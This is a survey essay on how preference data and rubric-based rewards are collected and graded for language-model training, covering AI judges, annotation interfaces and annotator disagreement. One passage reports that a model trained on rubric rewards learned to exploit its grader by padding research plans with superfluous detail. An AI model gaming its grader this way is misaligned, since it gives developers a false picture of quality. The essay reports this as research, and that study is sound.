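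Scoring each answer alone is also better when an AI judge has a clear criterion, such as whether the answer followed the format, because style affects its scores less than its comparisons. Developers increasingly use rubrics in this setting. Scoring is also convenient during reinforcement learning, since each new answer can get a reward without a second answer to compare it with.

Graded comparisons are slightly better than plain choices for training a reward model on general preferences, but only if the training uses the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained this way for reinforcement learning because theirs were the most accurate, though the best one was first trained on scores.

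Comparisons are most useful when the answers are close and no written criterion captures the difference, such as when two strong models each write a decent short story. People can tell which story they prefer without being able to say that one deserves a 6 and the other a 5. An AI judge can also make these comparisons if it is shown the pair in both orders and allowed to call a tie, but the developer should first check on a sample that it isn't just choosing the story with the more confident tone.

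## Do rubrics make human and AI raters more reliable?

A rubric replaces one broad question about an answer with several narrow ones. The hope is that raters who disagree about which answer is better will still agree on whether an answer mentions side effects. Rubrics make it easier to see what raters disagree about, but much of the disagreement remains. Getting AI judges to agree on a rubric doesn't necessarily bring their ratings closer to people's.

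### From annotators to AI judges

When Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained the chatbot Sparrow in 2022, they gave annotators one rule at a time, such as not making threats. Annotators tried to get Sparrow to break the rule, then judged whether it had. The team used these judgments to train a model that predicted rule-breaking. Unlike a plain preference label, a judgment on a named rule records what was wrong with an answer.

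In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to check short statements about each answer, for instance whether a refusal contained an apology or judged the user. They added a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary reward model's score. As with a constitution, a developer can change its policy by editing the statements.

These rules applied to many prompts. *HealthBench*, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, instead uses criteria that physicians wrote for medical conversations, and a language model grades the answers. That same year, Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* used prompt-specific rubrics as a training signal, extending reinforcement learning to questions whose answers can't be checked simply.

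### Turning a rubric into a reward

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for AI tools that search the web and write long reports, give every criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights are for pitfalls, such as factual errors. If w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

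Suppose the rubric for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue gives 5 points for attributing the colour to scattering, 3 for keeping to one sentence, and −2 for claiming that the sky reflects the sea. A two-sentence answer that attributes the colour to scattering but also claims that the sky reflects the sea earns 5 points, misses the 3 for length, and loses 2. Its score is (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375, where 8 is the sum of the positive points.

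In reinforcement learning, this number can serve directly as the reward. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the group averages 0.2, training reinforces the answer that scored 0.375, including its mistake about the sea.

The weights also determine which faults matter more. An answer that keeps to one sentence, mentions scattering and repeats the mistake scores 6/8, or 0.75. A correct answer in two sentences scores 5/8, or 0.625. A developer who prefers the correct answer needs a heavier penalty for the mistake. InstructGPT's annotators settled such conflicts case by case, but a rubric writer has to settle them in advance.

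*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Each research goal had a rubric of ten criteria, and the reward was the share of them that the plan met. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. Only the grader had the rubric, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons.

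The model also learned to exploit the marking. Longer plans tend to meet more criteria, so the team penalised any plan over 750 words. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. Even so, experts judged its plans more feasible than the original model's in only 36% of comparisons.

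### How well people agree on a single criterion

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, studied automated essay scoring (AES) with 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. Two to five people marked each answer, after training that included trial ratings and a discussion of the results. The table shows their agreement on three of the economics tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows any number of raters and missing ratings.

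| Criterion | Nudging people to save energy | Pilots' strike | Choosing a start-up's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a serious attempt (yes or no) | 0.680 | 0.147 | 0.822 |
| Refers to the problem (yes or no) | 0.648 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion (yes or no) | 0.035 | 0.321 | 0.535 |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 0.302 | 0.639 | 0.374 |
| Number of arguments (0 to 4) | 0.311 | 0.392 | 0.579 |
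| Total score | 0.653 | 0.674 | 0.579 |

When asked whether answers to the energy task reached a clear conclusion, the three raters were unanimous on only 29% of them, compared with 25% if each rater had chosen yes or no at random. The same question was much more reliable on the start-up task. A criterion that sounds easy to check can still be unreliable on some tasks, so developers have to test it on the answers it will be used for.

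The 0.147 for serious attempts at the strike task is low mainly because nearly every student passed, which made chance agreement high. The raters were unanimous on 93% of those answers.

The total score, which leaves out the first criterion, had an alpha at least as high as any criterion it included. One would expect this if some of the errors on individual criteria are noise that partly cancels in the sum. A total can therefore be a usable reward even when its parts are unreliable, but using a single criterion to diagnose what a model does badly requires more caution.

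Baumartz and colleagues then replaced one person at a time with an AI judge. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement in the group stayed the same or rose for 91 of 103 measures, including the total scores. This is limited evidence for the judges because the team tried about 50 or more combinations on each task, so the best one may have done well partly by luck. Where people barely agree, a judge can also easily replace one of them without lowering agreement. The study had no established correct scores to test the judges against, and the team still considers validation against human ratings necessary.

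### AI judges stricter than experts

For their benchmark, Sharma and colleagues had nine experts mark 303 reports as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying each criterion. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same reports, and their agreement with the experts, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57. When the team counted "partially satisfied" as not satisfied, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. HealthBench reports a similar figure, 0.709, for agreement between its AI grader and physicians.

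Yes-or-no marking raises agreement by nearly 20 points, but part of that gain comes from having fewer marks to choose from. A judge guessing at random would score about 0.50 with two equally common marks and 0.33 with three. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges score about 0.46 with two marks and 0.32 with three. Yes-or-no marking still looks more reliable, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores. It also kept the three research tools in the same order, so giving up partial credit lost little.

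In the study of research plans, the judges' errors were mostly failing plans on criteria that the experts said were met. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts in 89% to 98% of cases where the experts found that a plan missed a criterion, but in only 22% to 49% of cases where the experts found that it met one. If the experts passed 80 of 100 items, the judges would pass about 29, based on the rates for their majority vote on the trained model's plans.

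The experts and the judges may have applied different standards to the same criterion, so this result need not mean that the judges misread the plans. Goel and colleagues found that the experts were generally lenient and passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges were told to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive.

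A judge's strictness matters most when a developer reports an absolute score or sets a pass mark. It can do less harm in training that compares each answer with its group's average, because uniform strictness cancels out, as it does in a pairwise comparison. Strictness still does harm there if the judge is stricter with some kinds of answer than with others.

In this study, the judges agreed with the experts more closely on overall preferences than on individual rubric items. When choosing between two plans, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its kappa for individual rubric items was about 0.10, largely because it was so strict. The rubric did, however, give the developers more detail about a plan.

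### Agreement without alignment

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying a criterion that several AI judges disagree about brings the judges closer to human judgments. They committed their hypotheses and statistical tests to version control before the evaluation but did not file them with an outside registry.

Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored news summaries from the dataset SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench, and conversations from a dataset called USR Topical-Chat. All three datasets already had human ratings, which the researchers used only to evaluate the result. The procedure had four steps:

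1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses. For HealthBench, the researchers used its 34 categories of criteria as they stood.
2. The judges marked each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a fifth of the data, and gave reasons.
3. For every clause, the researchers counted how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts. They selected the most contested clauses, up to half of those in each part of the rubric and never more than five.
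4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the cases that had split the judges and their reasons. It attached examples of passes and failures where all five judges had agreed on some.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so as a control, the researchers had the same editor rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those they hadn't selected. The judges then scored the remaining data with each version of the rubric.

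| Dataset and rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| SummEval, contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| SummEval, other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench, contested clauses rewritten | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| HealthBench, other clauses rewritten | 0.359 | 0.665 |
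| USR, original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| USR, contested clauses rewritten | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| USR, other clauses rewritten | 0.678 | 0.748 |

(The last column gives macro-F1 for HealthBench and rank correlations for the other two, which measure how similarly the judges and people order the answers. It can't be compared across datasets.)

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses barely changed alpha, so choosing clauses by disagreement found places where the judges read the rubric differently. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The estimate is a fall of 0.007, with an interval from a fall of 0.037 to a rise of 0.021, so a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline is still possible.

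On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria. HealthBench was a weak test because the edited rubric criteria covered only 15% of the cases. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the others, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Consensus can rise without any gain in accuracy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a rubric clause says that a summary should cover the main points. Three of the five judges take "main points" to mean those the article gives the most space, as the experts did. The other two take it to mean those a reader most needs. On summaries where these readings conflict, only 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree, but the majority still sides with the experts.

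All ten pairs will agree whichever reading the rewritten clause adopts. The majority verdict will stay the same under the first reading but contradict the experts every time under the second. The judges' answers alone can't show which has happened, because they don't reveal how the experts read the clause.

Judges can also agree on a mistake. One HealthBench criterion fails an answer that asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. In its explanation, Haiku correctly wrote that the answer should fail, but it marked the criterion as met.

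High consensus among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric works, and a developer who edits a rubric to maximise consensus may make it worse. Disagreement is more informative because it shows which clauses are ambiguous. Han and Kim suggest using it to find those clauses, then consulting a small set of human labels or the original annotator instructions to decide what they should mean.

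The result comes from one editor and one round of edits. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and the other two were small, so the panel was less varied than its size might suggest. Still, this is one of the few tests of rubrics with judges from late 2026. With the original rubric, the judges' majority verdict on HealthBench reached a macro-F1 of 0.681, no better than the 0.709 from 2025, though the samples may differ. Disagreement among the physicians may limit how high this score can go.

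Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) did bring AI judges' scores closer to human scores in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. They turned each rubric into a fixed checklist and required the judge to cite evidence from the text, which a program checked where possible. They then used 200 human-scored examples to convert the judge's marks to the human scale. When GPT-4o marked student essays this way, its weighted kappa with human scores was 0.71, compared with 0.44 when it just read the rubric and gave a score.

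The rival methods in that comparison did not use this conversion, but Hong and colleagues report that in further tests it did not account for the whole gain. The judges were models from 2024. On the summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project, the Llama judges did better with other methods.

### The order of options and criteria

AI judges can still show position bias when they use a rubric, by favouring certain places in its list of possible scores. Xu and colleagues varied the number of options and found that, for five of their six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. This counts against yes-or-no marking, although the best judge showed little bias with any number of options.

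This bias can change which answer ranks first. The team ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores always listed in the same order and once averaging the results over balanced orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even the least biased judge changed its top choice on at least 21% of prompts, so some of these changes probably reflect close scores rather than a consistent preference for one position. In training data, each change would label a different answer as "chosen".

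The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for scores on four or six criteria, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The typical difference between the best and worst place was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8. A developer can avoid this problem by asking about each criterion separately, though this takes more calls to the judge.

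Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score options had almost no effect. Showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Shuffling the options is still the simpler remedy, mainly useful for judges with a strong bias. All six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the size of the effect in the leading closed models is unknown.

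### Who should write the rubric?

People wrote all 2,593 criteria in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. One person drafted the prompt and rubric, a second reviewed them and worked with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. The team avoided machine-written drafts because reviewers may anchor on a draft and overlook what is missing. The "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in each topic.

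The team then tested two changes to the criteria. Adding a few short examples raised the judges' agreement with experts, measured by macro-F1, by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase each criterion lowered it by 15 to 22 points. With yes-or-no marking, the rephrased criteria left agreement at 0.51 to 0.56, not far above guessing.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells expert labour, so independent confirmation would be useful. The experts also presumably marked the reports against the original wording. If so, part of the drop may come from judges and experts applying different versions of the criteria. That would still be a good reason to check any criterion a model has expanded.

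A lighter rewrite seems to do less harm. Han and Kim also told their editor to rewrite whole rubrics without adding requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. The harm in the earlier study may therefore have come from the added detail rather than from machine writing itself.

Models can also write usable rubrics themselves when given expert material. For the research plans, Goel and colleagues gave Llama 4 Maverick a published paper and had it write a research goal with 15 criteria, which Claude 4 Sonnet cut to ten. Experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. But they rated only the criteria they were shown, so the result doesn't show that the list was complete.

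Developers may have little choice but to use machine-written rubrics for training. The human-written benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion if the work is spread evenly. The machine learning part of the research-plan project alone used 6,872 training goals with ten criteria each, which would take about 74,000 hours at that rate. Writing rubrics by hand can be worthwhile for a benchmark with a hundred prompts, and developers can then use those rubrics to check models trained on machine-written ones.

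## What became of research on annotation interfaces?

Research on annotation interfaces continues, largely in university human-computer interaction groups. Developers seem to have adopted few of the resulting designs for collecting preferences. Some researchers have also shifted from making two answers easier to compare to deciding what help an AI model should give the annotator.

### The interfaces in use

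In his lecture on preference data, Lambert shows five kinds of interface, and each records something different:

| Interface | What a click records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research screen with a graded scale | Which answer is better, and by how much | Whether ordinary users would agree with a paid annotator |
| Side-by-side test inside a chatbot | A user's choice between two answers to their own question | How strong the preference is |
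| Public arena | A visitor's choice, or a tie | Whether the visitor checked the facts |
| Single thumb, up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | Whether another answer would have been better |
| Picking one image from several | The favourite | The order of the rest |

The graded scale records the most detail, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. His example of a side-by-side test shows nearly identical answers from two test versions of ChatGPT, so a user's choice between them may be close to random. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it can't form a chosen-rejected pair, but Kahneman-Tversky optimization can train a model on such ratings.

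Annotators can mark particular words or passages as good or bad, or write a critique. Lambert says these richer formats are harder to collect and not often used extensively.

### Splitting answers into claims

Two long answers are hard to compare because the reader has to remember one while reading the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface meant to reduce that load by using GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims. For example, a sentence saying that an actor has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims.

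The interface fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and connects similar claims in the two answers with keyword-labelled lines. Annotators can still read the full text, and opening the list of claims is optional.

In the main test, 160 people recruited online compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They picked the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, but took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among participants who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 points, compared with 4.7 overall.

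If annotators' errors were independent, a majority vote of three people who are each right 61.6% of the time would be right about 67% of the time. DxHF nearly matched that accuracy with one person taking 18 extra seconds, which seems a worthwhile use of time.

But "correct" here means matching the label in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, where crowdworkers used their own ideas of what was helpful. The test also used only ten pairs, so a 47-point improvement on one pair alone would produce the same average gain. The result is promising, but it needs repeating on more pairs with better-established answers.

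A follow-up with 36 people tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the fading. Each version received 108 judgments, so removing the links meant one fewer correct answer. Participants still rated the full version the most useful.

Shi and colleagues say the design suits factual and practical questions better than judgments of tone, style or coherence. One participant saw a risk of analysing the claims without reading the whole answer.

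### Comparing groups of robot behaviours

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) returned to the simulated robots of the 2017 work. Their interface arranges all the robot's recent attempts in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better.

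One such choice produces several training pairs. If one group has six clips and the other four, the program draws six pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. When the team used all 24 possible pairs instead, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. InstructGPT's rankings raised a similar problem, because the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. OpenAI solved this by training on all of a prompt's pairs in one batch.

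Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each interface. They produced 86.7% more pairs with the group interface than with ordinary comparisons, and a smaller share of the pairs were wrong (10.8% against 12.8%). The paper doesn't report how many judgments the group interface saved. At the same rate, collecting a fixed number of pairs would take about 46% less time. Robots trained on the group data also scored higher on average (1,043 against 648), but with ten participants the difference could be due to chance.

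The paper's main result, a 69% improvement in the trained robots, comes from simulated users who chose groups by looking at the true rewards. When the simulation limited every method to the same number of pairs, the advantage over ordinary comparison was no longer statistically significant. Comparing groups that an algorithm had chosen did worse than ordinary comparison. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting more pairs per minute, and perhaps some from letting a person decide what to compare.

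The method would be hard to transfer to chatbots. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that the chart would scale to language models. Users found the method more mentally demanding even with short clips, and they would have to read eight essays one by one.

### CriticGPT

Both of these interfaces reorganise what the annotator has to judge. OpenAI also tried giving annotators a model's opinion of the material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in code.

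The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code in ChatGPT's answers and describe them, so that the faults were known. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on those rankings. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, although these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

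In the assisted condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. They reviewed more thoroughly than people working alone, but reported more trivial or imaginary faults. CriticGPT alone was about as thorough as the assisted contractors but made more false reports, so the contractors helped mainly by removing some of those.

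The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have deferred to it.

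Finding more faults need not produce better labels. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. An unaided annotator misses 10 of them and wrongly reports a bug in 2 sound programs, which makes 12 wrong labels. With the critic's help, the annotator misses only 4 but accepts 8 false reports, which also makes 12. If all 8 come from the critic's errors about one programming library, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to any program that uses that library. A second annotator with the same critic will probably accept the same false reports.

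McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of this kind, which might make training worse. Training a model on the assisted labels would have tested this, but the experiment was too expensive to run.

### Evidence without a verdict

Later experiments varied what the AI helper shows annotators. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI judge had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this material.

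The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI judge was least confident. The judge was right about 60% of the time, while unaided annotators were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations selected by the less accurate judge still raised the annotators' accuracy to 73.3%. No other display produced a significant improvement.

Adding the reasoning and verdict helped most when the judge was right, raising annotators' accuracy to 86%, but made them significantly worse than unaided annotators when the judge was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. With only the evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the judge was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. No plausible mix of the two unaided figures averages to 69.3%, so one of them may be a misprint. Showing two opposing arguments had no clear effect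 in either case.

In a later round, when the same pool of annotators had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, cut the odds of a correct rating by about a quarter. A developer that keeps its annotators for months would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still makes their ratings more accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer model, GPT-5-mini, could help people answer questions it was unsure about. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically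 significant. People therefore gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors.

Annotators' attitudes toward AI may also affect how closely they check its work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had annotators correct tables of emissions data that an AI model had filled in. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Those who liked AI less corrected more of the errors and were more accurate. Paying bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half the annotators had skipped the survey on attitudes, so the link between attitudes and accuracy is tentative.

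These results suggest that CriticGPT's pre-filled form was risky because it gave annotators the model's conclusions before they had reached their own. The risk may be smaller for code, where a contractor can run the program to check a reported bug. For factual claims, the evidence better supports showing the sources and withholding the verdict, at least for annotators new to the task.

### From the annotator's screen to the judge's prompt

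Splitting an answer into claims also works as an instruction to an AI judge. Before their study with people, Shi and colleagues tested this by using a language model to simulate annotators on 50 pairs of answers. In one condition the model scored each whole answer for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and in others it scored the separate claims. The simulation multiplied the gap between the two answers' totals by a factor β, which sets how consistently the annotator follows the scores, and then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the result into a choice. At β = 0 the choice is random. Splitting the answers, dropping irrelevant claims and giving extra weight to linked ones was the most accurate method at every level of consistency tested.

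Some of that advantage may come from the arithmetic. The paper describes the claim scores as averaged, but its formula adds them. Suppose a judge gives two whole answers scores of 0.7 and 0.6. With β = 1, the simulated annotator picks the better one 52% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 7 and 6, and the annotator picks the better one 73% of the time, even though the scores contain no new information. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that splitting answers into claims improves an AI judge's own judgment.

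The AI judge at Google DeepMind also splits each sentence into claims before checking it, and it judged 87.7% of all 1,918 test sentences correctly. The published comparisons varied what annotators saw but not how the judge worked, so they don't show how much the splitting contributed.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out information needed to answer it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into subtasks, pass those where its confidence was low to people, and combine the results. On the difficult questions, accuracy rose by 25 points for reading comprehension and 10 points for questions that needed a web search. Accuracy didn't rise on three tests of spotting deception. The team suggests that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A judge that scores claims one at a time could similarly miss that an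 answer made up of true statements is misleading.

Asking an AI judge about one criterion per call is like giving an annotator one question per screen. The argument for separating the criteria is the finding, described in the section on rubrics, that a criterion's position in a list affects its score.

### Use by developers

The papers on DxHF and groupwise comparison report no use by a large developer, although both teams released their code. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on real training data with contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT, but its paper doesn't say that critics became part of routine labelling. Google DeepMind recruited its annotators through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, so its study doesn't show what Google's own raters see.

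At least one developer, Nvidia, banned its annotators from using language models when it collected HelpSteer3-Preference. That ban rules out an interface like DxHF, which needs a language model to find the claims in each response.

Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment research treats the interface as an implementation detail. Shi worked on both DxHF and the group interface and so has a stake in the argument, but the paper's comparison of six interfaces supports it. The two AI-company interfaces for judging text, Anthropic's and InstructGPT's, simply present the answers side by side or in a list.

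## What became of research on annotator disagreement?

Many researchers now try to explain annotator disagreement, but standard training methods still discard it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues write that language researchers long assumed every item had one correct label and treated disagreement as error. As they moved to more subjective tasks, many came to see it as information. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title), because people's values differ. Other researchers now doubt that many of the annotators' answers express preferences at all.

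Researchers can't tell from the votes on a single pair why annotators disagreed. Suppose seven of ten prefer answer A. A may be better, with each annotator having a 70% chance of choosing it, or 70% of people may like A and 30% like B, or several annotators may have had no view and clicked anyway. If A is better, more votes help, because a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But if tastes differ, a majority label discards the preference of the other 30%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out why annotators chose as they did, or ask the same people again.

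### Why annotators split

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as misreading instructions or clicking the wrong button, which better training or a clearer interface can reduce. Discussion also reduced disagreement among the researchers in OpenAI's summarization project, though they may have settled on a common standard rather than corrected mistakes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets that record each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The team counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

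The team developed a list of ten causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and three members then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| What the prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
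| Taste, for example in a comic poem | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people would understandably disagree about which is better.

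Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes by reading the pairs afterwards. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a careless click on a long answer could look like a preference for detail. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

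### Reward models and judges on split pairs

The Bradley-Terry formula assigns two responses a reward gap of zero whether annotators are evenly divided or indifferent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs that split annotators from pairs on which they agreed. They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen split pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every annotator's label instead didn't help.

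The team then trained models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. Two answers might both average 3 out of 5, but one that people either love or hate would get a larger variance than one everyone finds mediocre. Predicting the variance raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without reducing the models' accuracy at predicting annotators' choices. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect some disagreement, but they would still put the two pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

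An AI judge was also about as likely to name a winner when annotators disagreed as when they agreed on MultiPref (73.8% of split pairs against 73.1% of agreed ones), and somewhat less likely on HelpSteer2 (57.3% against 64.6%). Its choices favoured particular policies. Where annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

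A model that asks for clarification would therefore do worse on such a test, even if half its users like being asked. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. This would make the benchmarks fairer, but developers would still need another way to test how models handle those prompts.

### Differences between people and countries

Researchers who study differences in values need to know who gave each judgment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on controversial subjects. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

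Preferences differed even when people asked nearly the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists, seven religious and seven irreligious participants rated the answers. The ranking of the models also depended on who took part. Mistral 7B placed seven ranks higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B seven ranks lower among those from Asia. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random, so no single model is likely to suit most people best.

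The choice of annotators affected people who weren't asked. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the US sample as a whole tended to be slightly better off than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

PRISM's participants could choose only among the answers the models gave them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that this hides many preferences. For example, when a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every answer is secular, the labels won't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

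The team, mostly Meta employees, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among an ordinary Llama answer and three answers edited to express different values. Some sets contrasted traditional with secular values, and others contrasted security with self-expression. People varied widely within every country, while 21 language models answering in English clustered around secular, self-expressive values. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range.

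Part of that difference may come from how the scores were calculated. Each participant saw 20 prompts, or about seven for each of the two contrasts if they were equally common. Someone choosing at random on seven prompts can easily get an extreme average. The models answered all the prompts, so chance affected their scores less. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

The usual method of drawing four answers independently from a model didn't fix the problem, since only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional answer. Telling the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Fine-tuning on these more varied answers taught models to favour any of the four values, with win rates of roughly 70% to 90% over the original model. Fine-tuning on the usual answers gave win rates near 50%. An AI judge both chose the training labels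 and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the variety of answers matters but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

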